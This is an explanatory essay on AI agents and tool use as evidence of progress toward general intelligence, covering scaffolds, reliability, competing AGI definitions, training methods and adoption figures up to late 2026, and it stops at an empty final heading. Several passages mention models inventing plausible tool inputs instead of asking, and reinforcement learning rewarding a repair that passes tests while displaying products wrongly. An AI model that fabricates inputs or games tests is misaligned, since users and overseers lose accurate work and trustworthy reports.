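# AI agents and tool use as signs of progress toward general intelligence

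## What AI agents, tool use and general capability mean

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A simple chatbot uses such a model only to answer questions. An agent can also open files, run programs, search the web or click through a booking site. Between 2025 and 2026, agents became good enough for people to give them real work every day. Researchers and companies disagree about whether this is progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. They disagree partly because they use the terms differently.

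The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, traces the confusion back to the 1970s and finds that it persists at the leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The loop definition is closer to Anthropic's, since both describe how a system works rather than the service a customer gets. It is also easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a system contains a loop, whereas independence is a matter of degree. However, it leaves out learning from experience, which Lassiter and Bent count as part of being an agent, so a system that repairs a thousand programs without learning from any of them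 can still qualify.

### One run of an agent

Suppose that an online shop's product pages crash whenever a product has no reviews. The owner gives a coding agent an instruction: find the cause, repair it and make sure that the shop's tests pass. (Tests are small programs that run the shop's code and report whether the results are right.)

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, puts together a text. It contains the owner's instruction, some standing rules and a list of tools, such as searching the code, opening a file, changing a file and running a command.
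2. The model answers with a tool call. This is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details the tool needs, here a search of the code for the word "rating". The model cannot search anything itself. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, a list of three files, to the text.
3. The scaffold sends the whole text back to the model, which now produces a call to open one of the files. The trouble is there. The code divides the sum of the ratings by the number of reviews, and with no reviews it divides by zero.
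4. The model calls for a change, so that the code returns an empty value when there are no reviews, and then calls for a run of the tests. One test fails, because the product page tries to round the empty value to one decimal place.
5. With the failure message now in the text, the model calls for a second change, and the page shows "No reviews yet" instead. The tests pass.
6. The model writes an ordinary message about the repair, with no tool call in it. The scaffold treats that as the end of the run. The run could also have stopped at a limit on steps, time or money, or because the model had a question for the owner.

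The failed test is important because the agent learned from it that the first repair was incomplete. A chatbot with one chance to answer would have given the owner that incomplete repair. But every result also stays in the text, so a misreading at step three can spoil everything after it.

A repair can pass the tests and still be bad. The model could have stopped the crash by making the code return zero instead of an empty value. The tests might well pass, but every new product would appear as the worst-rated in the shop. Passing the tests is a checkable task, meaning that a program can mark the result right or wrong, while deciding how an unreviewed product should appear is open-ended because somebody has to judge the result.

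The scaffold (or harness) carries messages, controls which tools the model can use and which of them need the owner's permission, and manages memory. In a simple setup the model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the record each time. When the record grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold shortens it or keeps notes in a file. A success rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, and recommend testing the whole system, partly because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They concede that this has the awkward consequence of making the intelligence credited to a model depend on its scaffold, as though a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

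### Capability and dependability

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, and testers usually report it as an average success rate. Its dependability is how consistently it behaves across repeated runs, how well it withstands small changes, how well it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how mild its failures are. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at a set of ten repairs. The first always completes the same eight and fails the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any repair on each attempt. If each agent attempts every repair five times, the first has a perfect record on eight of them, while the second has about a 33% chance of a perfect record on any given repair (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A shop owner can learn which repairs to give the first agent, but can never safely leave the second unsupervised. Burnell and colleagues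 warn that repeated runs of the same task by an agent can produce "wildly different results", particularly when the task is complex and has many steps.

### What different definitions of AGI make of agents

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, which quotes The New Stack's report of the briefing, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The term also used to matter legally, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made some rights depend on the arrival of AGI. A version of the contract that Willison (2026) quotes required an independent panel of experts to verify that arrival. Brockman said at the briefing that the term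 no longer triggered anything in a contract.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tries to define AGI more precisely by separating performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). "Competent" means reaching at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Below these is "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A system counts as Competent AGI only if it reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging. Morris and colleagues disagreed with some commentators who already called such models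 AGI because they could handle almost any subject. They argued that breadth is not enough if a model writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct.

The framework puts autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" through "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Consultant" up to "AI as an Agent". The top level means full autonomy, which its designers expected to require Exceptional AGI or better. The shop's repair agent would sit much lower, near the consultant, since it does substantial work but only when the owner calls on it. The scale is separate because greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. On this view, the spread of agents is direct evidence of what people are willing to delegate and only indirect evidence of general ability. The framework has a large gap, however, because it includes no benchmark and leaves open which tasks belong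 on the list and what share of them a system must pass.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A chatbot that waits for each question could hardly qualify, so the definition requires something like an agent. A coding agent still falls far short, because software is only one of many kinds of work. The definition is attractive because people have reason to care whether machines can do their jobs. Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence have no clear market value, and that law or custom may keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Early in 2026, when people were calling coding agents AGI, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reviewed the main definitions and found that current systems met none of them. Todd tested the economic definition by asking whether an employer would rather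 hire the AI for almost any job. Some defenders of the agents answered that the raw intelligence was already there and only the scaffolding was missing. Todd doubted this, and added that a system nobody has built yet is not AGI in any case. After the launch of Astra, Bauschard (2026) judged in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that agency had advanced greatly, but that AI still did not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

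OpenAI also has a five-stage scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners with human-level problem-solving, agents that take actions, innovators that aid invention, and organizations, meaning AI that can do an organization's work. According to Quartz, agents at the third stage can act for "several days" on a user's behalf. Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024) points out that none of the stages is called AGI. The scale is poor evidence that agents are a step toward AGI because it ranks them above reasoners by definition. Anyone who accepts it has already assumed, without proof, that a good agent is nearer to AGI than a good reasoner.

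Another approach comes from psychology. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score it out of a hundred, with ten points for each of ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

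This scheme gives points for planning, as a part of reasoning, but none for taking actions as such or for some of what a scaffold does. Hendrycks and colleagues call certain workarounds "capability contortions", such as using a search tool to make up for unreliable recall or a very long text to make up for the lack of lasting memory. The repair agent relied on the long-text workaround at every step, when the scaffold resent the whole record. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that with equal weights a system that can retain nothing still earns points toward general intelligence for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile beside the total.

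Burnell and colleagues also divide the mind into ten faculties, but they disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They list tool use among the abilities to test, and they accept any method of remembering that lets a system keep track of information over time. An agent that writes notes to a file and consults them a week later could earn credit for memory under their framework, but would get little from Hendrycks and colleagues.

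A hypothetical agent illustrates the differences. It repairs software better than 90% of professional programmers and works unattended for three days at a stretch. In most other fields it does worse than an ordinary professional, and it keeps only notes in files from one job to the next.

| Definition | What it takes to pass | Verdict on this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Fails; Emerging AGI with Expert skill in one field |
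| The Charter (OpenAI) | High autonomy, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Fails; autonomous, but in one line of work |
| Stage three of OpenAI's ladder (Quartz) | Acting for several days on a user's behalf | Passes |
| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks on all ten | Fails; no lasting memory of its own |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance could confirm the claim. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labor broadly. The DeepMind levels and the ten abilities did not confirm the claim, and neither did AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning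 unfamiliar tasks. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not carry over to the models of late 2026. Even so, the definitions measure different quantities, and further achievements by agents cannot settle which quantity people ought to mean.

### What would count as a sign of progress

It is easier to judge whether AI is progressing toward general intelligence than whether it has got there, because judging progress doesn't require agreement on exactly what counts as general intelligence. It still requires a sign that people can trust, and such a sign has to meet three requirements.

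A sign of progress must be measurable, so that different testers can apply the same procedure and get comparable results. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. For comparisons with people, Burnell and colleagues want human volunteers to do the same tasks as the AI, under the same conditions and with the same tools.

An agent's performance on a task is a sign of progress toward general intelligence only if it tracks general ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity to mean that a test measures the broad ability it is supposed to measure. Skill at repairing software might reflect reasoning and planning that would be equally useful for running a clinic, or it might reflect extensive familiarity with code. If it reflects reasoning and planning, gains in software repair should come with gains in work that has little in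 common with it.

A sign of general capability must also be something that narrow training alone can't produce. A company can train a model on many thousands of software repairs, using automated tests to grade them. Burnell and colleagues recommend held-out tasks, which are private problems the model has not seen before. These guard against memorized answers but less well against practice, because a model can be very familiar with a kind of bug even if it has never seen the particular one in a private program.

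Agents' progress is easy to measure, at least where a program can check the result. It is unclear whether their gains also reflect general ability, or whether narrow training on similar tasks would be enough to produce them.

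## What made agents usable for everyday work

The loop that drives today's agents predates useful agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces it to three research systems, which it dates to 2023. Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a calculator or a search engine. ReAct made a model alternate between writing out its reasoning, taking an action and reading the result, and most agents still work this way. Reflexion made an agent write a critique of its failed attempt and read it before trying again.

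In the spring of 2023, developers wrote programs that called GPT-4 in a loop. The best known, Auto-GPT, worked toward a user's goal without further instructions. It attracted enormous attention but completed few tasks, because it tended to drift from the goal or repeat the same searches. Agents also did poorly on formal tests. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the best agents at first succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with about 78% for people. On TravelPlanner, where the task is to plan a trip of several days within a budget and other limits, GPT-4 could usually satisfy any one limit, but it satisfied all of them in only 0.6% of cases.

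The agents of 2023 already had a loop, tools and a crude memory. Several later changes to the models and the scaffolds around them made the same design useful.

### Training on checkable tasks

Learning to continue text teaches a language model a lot about code but gives it no practice at repairing code. One result is that models often guess. Albayaydh and colleagues describe an experiment in which users left out a detail that a tool needed, and the models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the real one.

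Agents practice tasks through reinforcement learning. Suppose a company has a program with a known bug and a set of tests that the correct program passes. It gives the model an isolated copy of the program and has it attempt the repair eight times. Two attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the model's choices in the two successful attempts, which scored 0.75 above average, more likely, and its choices in the other six slightly less likely. Over many thousands of problems, this strengthens habits that lead to a pass, such as searching the code before changing it and rerunning the tests afterward, without anyone having to describe those habits or grade the individual steps.

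*2026*, an essay that the investment firm Sequoia published in January of that year, credits reinforcement learning and better scaffolds with keeping agents on track for longer. Sequoia makes money from AI companies, and the essay offers no measurements to separate the two causes. A weakness of reinforcement learning is that the model learns to pass the tests it gets. If no test covered the online shop's display, the bad repair that returned zero for unreviewed products would earn full reward.

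### Reasoning before acting

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first widely used model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. An agent can use this reasoning to compare possible actions, or to notice that a plan violates one of the user's conditions, before it changes anything. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because a wrong action, such as deleting a file, is harder to undo than a badly worded sentence.

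Stronger reasoning models alone raised the TravelPlanner score from 0.6% to about 10%. Adding outside programs that checked each plan and reported its faults to the model raised the score to about 65% in the best configuration that Albayaydh and colleagues report. More reasoning does not always help. In a study of ten leading agents, extra reasoning stopped helping once the record of the run had grown too long for the model to use well. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, another set of tests, higher reasoning settings lowered accuracy in most runs.

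### Recovering from errors

Agents make many small mistakes when they call tools. ToolScan, a study of these mistakes, sorted them into seven types, including giving a tool the wrong kind of value, repeating a call needlessly and calling a function that does not exist. When a call fails, a modern scaffold returns the error message to the model as an ordinary result, and a model that has practiced on many failed calls can usually correct the next one.

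The effect on long tasks is large. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of a mistake at each. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it notices and repairs four out of every five mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting harm, and it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The agent makes just as many mistakes in both cases. (The sum treats the steps as independent, which real steps are not.)

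When an agent runs into trouble, recovery depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated each session's outcome and the user's understanding of the task from the transcript. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still got at least part of what they wanted 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for users with at least an intermediate understanding. Novices were also much more likely to give up before any code was written.

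### Keeping the record manageable

Each result an agent receives makes its record longer, and agents perform worse when the record is long. Albayaydh and colleagues report that web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came after a long history. The information they needed was still in the record. Most often, the agents lost track of the original goal and got stuck in loops, much as Auto-GPT had. Coding agents in long conversations reread files and retried calls that had already failed.

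Scaffolds now shorten the record in two main ways. In compaction, when the record approaches its limit, the model writes a summary of the goal, the work so far, the failed attempts and the next step, and the run continues from that summary. In folding, the agent does a subtask in a separate branch, and the main record keeps only the result. For example, the shop's agent might have to open forty files to find every page that displays a rating, but the main record would keep a single line: three pages display ratings, and one of them crashes.

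Either method can discard something important. If the owner said at the start not to change the checkout page and the summary omits this, the agent loses the instruction. Companies have also enlarged the record that a model can take in, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gained room for about a million tokens (pieces of words) in April 2026. The extra room makes summaries less frequent, but the web agents started having trouble well before they ran out of room.

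### Connecting to other software

In 2023, a programmer who wanted an agent to use a calendar or a database usually had to write a connection for that particular agent and service. Connecting five agents to twenty services would take a hundred connections. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, sets a common format. Each service lists its tools, describing what each one does and what inputs it needs, and any agent that follows the protocol can read the list and call the tools. The same five agents and twenty services then need twenty-five pieces of software, one for each. Events in a service connected through the protocol can now also trigger an agent's task, a feature OpenAI announced in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

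A common format gives models access to more tools but doesn't make them better at choosing among them. Albayaydh and colleagues note that failure rates generally rise as the set of tools grows and becomes more varied. They also cite a test in which models using a dedicated tool-calling format made the wrong number of calls more often than models writing their calls as ordinary text.

Much software offers no direct connection for agents, so they operate it through the screen. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at a certain point, and the scaffold performs it and sends a new screenshot. Anthropic released an early version of screen control in October 2024. On WebArena, where agents operate websites, the first agents scored 14%, and a specialized system reached 61.7% about eighteen months later. Screen control is slower than a direct connection,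 and mistakes are harder to recover from because a click in the wrong place often produces no error message.

### Running several agents at once

Users do not need to watch an agent work through an hour-long task. Current products let them start several agents, each in its own workspace, and check on each one when it finishes or asks a question. An agent can also split a job among copies of itself, although Albayaydh and colleagues find that the effort of coordinating the copies often cancels out the benefit.

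Most people still run one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once during a week in June 2026. Attention is one limit on how many agents a person can run. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes heavy users who feel mentally exhausted from supervising several streams of work. If each task needs half an hour of the user's time for instructions and review, one person can supervise at most sixteen tasks in an eight-hour day.

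### When delegating saves time

An agent is reliable enough for a task when delegating the task takes less of a person's time, on average, than doing it by hand. Whether it does depends as much on the task as on the agent.

Suppose that briefing the agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing its work takes 20. If the work is bad, the person throws it away and does the task by hand. For a task that takes *T* minutes by hand and an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is:

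30 + (1 − *p*) × *T*

Suppose briefing an agent and reviewing its work takes 30 minutes, and the person has to do the task themselves if the agent fails. Delegating a task that would take the person *T* minutes then saves time on average if the agent's chance of success is greater than 30/*T*. For a two-hour task, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the person spends an average of 54 minutes instead of 120. Delegating a 15-minute task wastes time even if the agent always succeeds, because briefing and review take twice as long as the task.

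Long tasks can be worth delegating even at a low success rate, which helps explain why people put up with agents that often fail. But this calculation rests on some generous assumptions. Longer work usually takes longer to review, and agents succeed less often at it. People also have to step in while the agent is working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the company's own research needed at least one intervention. Short tasks can also be worth delegating if they are very easy to describe and check. With one minute of briefing and two of review, delegating the 15-minute task saves time on average once the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time.

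The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer catches every failure. Let *m* be the share of failed results that get past the review, and *L* the time it eventually takes to discover and repair one of them. The expected time becomes:

30 + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *m*) × *T* + *m* × *L*]

For the two-hour task, the success rate needed to break even rises steeply:

| Cost of a missed failure | Review misses none | Review misses 1 in 100 | Review misses 1 in 10 |
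|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (two working days) | 25% | 30% | 56% |
| 100 hours | 25% | 50% | 87% |

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time is therefore useful for work that the user can check thoroughly, but risky where mistakes are serious and hard to see. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) compare the cost of building software with the cost of buying it. They similarly count the costs of checking and expected failures separately from the cost of writing the code, and leave open whether better agents reduce anything except the cost of writing.

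### Why code came first

Tests make code unusually easy to check, which helps at every stage described so far. Companies can use tests to reward a model in training. During a run, a failed test prompts another attempt, as it did in the shop. Afterward, the tests catch failures that a tired reviewer would miss, which moves the user toward the left of the table. Programmers also keep a history of every version of their code, so they can often undo a bad change in minutes, which limits the damage from a missed failure. A lawyer who sends out a contract with a faulty clause has no comparable tests to catch the mistake and no comparable way to undo it.

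Johnston and colleagues likewise describe software as a field where AI's output is "comparatively easy to verify", and their usage figures fit this account. Among business customers whose job titles they knew, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their AI output through Codex and the rest through ChatGPT, while the average Codex share in legal teams was 1.9%. Ease of checking is probably not the whole reason, however. Engineers already worked with the command line, where the first agents ran, and the engineers who built the agents could try them on their own work. Inside OpenAI, where staff had training and no limits on use, legal and recruiting teams went from almost no use of Codex in January 2026 to heavy use by May.

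Even in code, tests do not catch every error. Malo and colleagues cite the case of a physicist who supervised a coding agent on scientific software and found a physically invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. Some projects accept agents' work without anyone who could notice such errors. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks public code, examined 268 agent-written changes that established projects accepted in July and August 2026 and found no human reviewer on record for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and a developer may have read the code before submitting it, but the figure suggests that many people rely on automated checks or on trust.

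### The main releases, and the threshold of late 2025

Agents spread from the programmer's command line to ordinary office software in about eighteen months.

| Date | Release | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A coding agent that runs from the command line |
| April 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | A similar command-line agent |
| October 2025 | Claude Code on the web | The same agent without the command line |
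| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex and the Codex desktop app | A stronger coding model, and one window for managing several agents |
| April 2026 | "Codex for (almost) Everything" | Screen control and a longer record, for office work as well as code |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | An agent for multi-step office tasks, inside ChatGPT |
| September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Agents that stay on and keep their context between tasks |

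The dates for Claude Code come from Axios, and the history of Codex up to June 2026 comes from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes Dots as agents that "retain context and keep working over time". The framework has changed less than the products. Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots all use the same one, according to 凤凰网's report of the September launch. OpenAI built it for repairing code and then extended it to spreadsheets and email.

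People often say that agents began to work in late 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Both models ran inside agents that people already had, and none of the products in the table dates from those two months. In January 2026 Sequoia wrote that coding agents had crossed a threshold "in the last few weeks". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December as he tried to find out what agents could do.

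These are impressions, and Sequoia had investments to promote, but the delegation calculation shows how a gradual improvement could feel sudden. In the two-hour task where review misses one failure in ten, each miss wastes two working days. An agent that succeeds half the time loses its user an average of 12 minutes per task, so a sensible person tries it and gives up. At 60% it saves about 8 minutes, and at 80% about 49. A gradual improvement from 50% to 60% is therefore enough to make delegating the task worthwhile. If many kinds of task pass that point within a few months, people's habits can change much faster than the technology.

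The way people used agents also changed over that winter. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The agents may have been breaking less code, or new users may have brought other kinds of work. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users gave Codex. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These figures reflect what people were willing to request, and some of the requests may have failed.

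There is a case for an earlier date, because Malo and colleagues find that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025, when the first coding agents appeared. Late 2025 better marks when many users began to hand over whole tasks. Adoption then grew rapidly for several reasons that are hard to separate. Fortune (2026) reported in March that weekly use of Codex had more than tripled after the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, but the desktop app came out in the same month as the model, and 虎嗅网 also points to lower costs and free allowances.

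### Who uses agents, and for what

Agents are now a normal tool for professional programmers. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. About 39% used Claude Code, up from 18% in January, while 21% used GitHub Copilot and 16% Codex. JetBrains sells programming tools, including its own agents, but it weighted the results to represent developers around the world. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a lower figure for daily use, 37% in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Its respondents included students and academics, and the survey ran slightly earlier, but even among its developers only 40% reported daily use. The true share of programmers who use agents daily is therefore uncertain, though both surveys show use rising fast.

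OpenAI's own counts show agents spreading beyond programming. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 and 1.6 million by early March. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million, about 20% of them knowledge workers other than developers, who mostly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported 10 million users in July. By late September the total had passed 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). The July and September totals include ChatGPT Work, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The counts also treat somebody who tries an agent once in a week the same as somebody who uses it all day.

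Most of the public still uses AI to answer questions. Even 35 million is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. In June, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an employer.

Anthropic's study shows in the most detail what people do with a coding agent. Over the whole period, 56% of sessions were spent writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% were spent operating software, such as installing it or keeping it running, and 14% planning changes or working out how existing code behaved. The remaining 13% produced data analysis or documents, and that share roughly doubled over the seven months, to about 20% by April. People in jobs unrelated to software did almost as well as programmers. Of their sessions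 that produced code, 29% ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. These rates look low because the standard is strict, and nearly 90% of sessions in both groups achieved at least part of the aim.

In the average Claude Code session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, leaving the rest to the agent. A typical session had about four instructions, each leading to about ten actions by the agent. These figures describe supervised work, because the study left out agents that run with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity.

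## The case that agents show general intelligence has arrived or is near

Some people conclude from the progress of agents that AGI has already arrived. Others think it has not, but that agents are improving fast enough to get there within a few years. The two views need different evidence. The first needs a reasonable standard for AGI and evidence that current systems meet it. The second needs an explanation of why the trend will last and why it would lead to general ability, not just better programming.

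### Agents that "figure things out"

The claim that AGI is here is older than useful agents. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the leading language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could already run many kinds of program. It argued that later models would be much better but no more general.

Sequoia's essay of January 2026 calls long-running coding agents "functionally AGI". It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which takes some knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until something works. Sequoia argues that language models got their knowledge from the training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and their reasoning from o1 in late 2024, and that coding agents then added persistence, because they could work for long stretches, fix their own mistakes and decide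 what to do next.

The essay's main example is a founder who asks an agent to find somebody to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, but job titles reveal little about who is good at the work, so it turns to conference talks on YouTube. It checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter, then which of those have been posting less, since that might mean they are tired of their current job. Of the three who remain, one has just changed jobs and another runs a company that has just raised money, so the agent drafts an email to the third. The agent does all this in 31 minutes without being told how.

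The example shows how an agent differs from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the agent did the job well. Sequoia does not report whether the candidate was suitable or even replied. A bad choice would have looked just as convincing after 31 minutes, because recruiting has no check like the failed test that revealed the incomplete repair in the online shop.

Sequoia's partners acknowledge that they have no authority to propose a technical definition, that agents still lose track of what they are doing, and that agents could probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes. They reply that the failures are "increasingly fixable". The argument depends most on its definition, which leaves out how many kinds of thing a system must figure out and how often it must succeed. Even Auto-GPT might have met that definition on the occasions when it worked. Sequoia also suggests a practical test,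 whether a business can "hire" an agent, and lists products that work as recruiters, junior lawyers and mathematicians. But doing one of these jobs doesn't show that an agent can do others, and Sequoia doesn't say what result would change its view.

### Breadth and depth instead of perfection

Four academics made a more careful case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Johnson, writing for the University of California, gives an account of the argument by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy to computer science. They take general intelligence to mean breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with depth, or strong performance within those areas. Their argument has four steps:

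1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or can do every mental task.
2. We recognize it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models show breadth and depth, on stronger evidence than we normally ask of a person.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have general intelligence if people do. For the fourth step of their argument, they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, for which they cite a 2025 experiment where people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they set aside because very few people reach it either.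 They judge that the best models have already reached the first two levels.

The argument does not depend on agents. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but acted only when asked. They concede that even coding agents usually wait for a user to start a task, but argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Agents' successes can therefore add to their evidence, but an agent's failure to run a project without help would do little to weaken it.

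Philosophers replying at Daily Nous disputed the second and third steps. Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so behavior alone cannot be enough. Maudlin thinks we are right to infer intelligence from a person's behavior because we know the person has a human brain, and that we lack this reason with a computer. If so, the double standard that Chen and colleagues object to may be a proper use of what we know. This is a serious objection to the claim that models are intelligent, but it matters much less to an employer, since a table that could do all of a company's accounts would be as useful as an accountant.

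Daniel Story found a different problem in Chen and colleagues' argument. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, they call the demand biased toward humans, although their own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. I think this limits what the argument can establish, because a model could have an ordinary person's kind of intelligence and still fall well short of the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter, which no single person meets.

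The argument depends most on the claim that behavior is enough to show general intelligence. Chen and colleagues also hold that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, so refuting them would take a broad pattern of failure on problems that ordinary people can solve, not one embarrassing failure.

Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, largely accepts their conclusion but includes tools in the argument. Duraisamy had dismissed AGI as a distraction but reconsidered early in 2026 after using the newest models. "Jagged" means that the models work at expert level on some tasks and fail at others, and "operational" means that we should judge them by what they do. Duraisamy argues that much of the improvement comes from scaffolds that let a model run code, check its mathematics and try again.

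### An AGI that is "barely competent"

After GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester reached a milder verdict, using a definition it had written thirteen months earlier. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the lowest of four stages.

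Forrester looked for three abilities:

- **Building tools.** Astra passed easily. While playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, it wrote its own software libraries without anyone asking for them.
- **Learning.** Astra barely passed. It improved during a session but kept nothing afterward, and it did best with a scaffold from OpenAI that helped its memory.
- **Collaboration.** Astra could clarify a goal through conversation, though not reliably. It could not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

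Forrester wrote its criteria in advance, which protects it from the charge that it chose them to fit Astra. But it defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across different fields, while its first stage requires only effective work within one field under close supervision. A good coding agent could pass that stage without being general or autonomous. The verdict therefore depends on whether the first step toward AGI should count as a kind of AGI. Forrester's next stage, "independent", would be a more demanding test of the same forecast.

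### The argument from the trend

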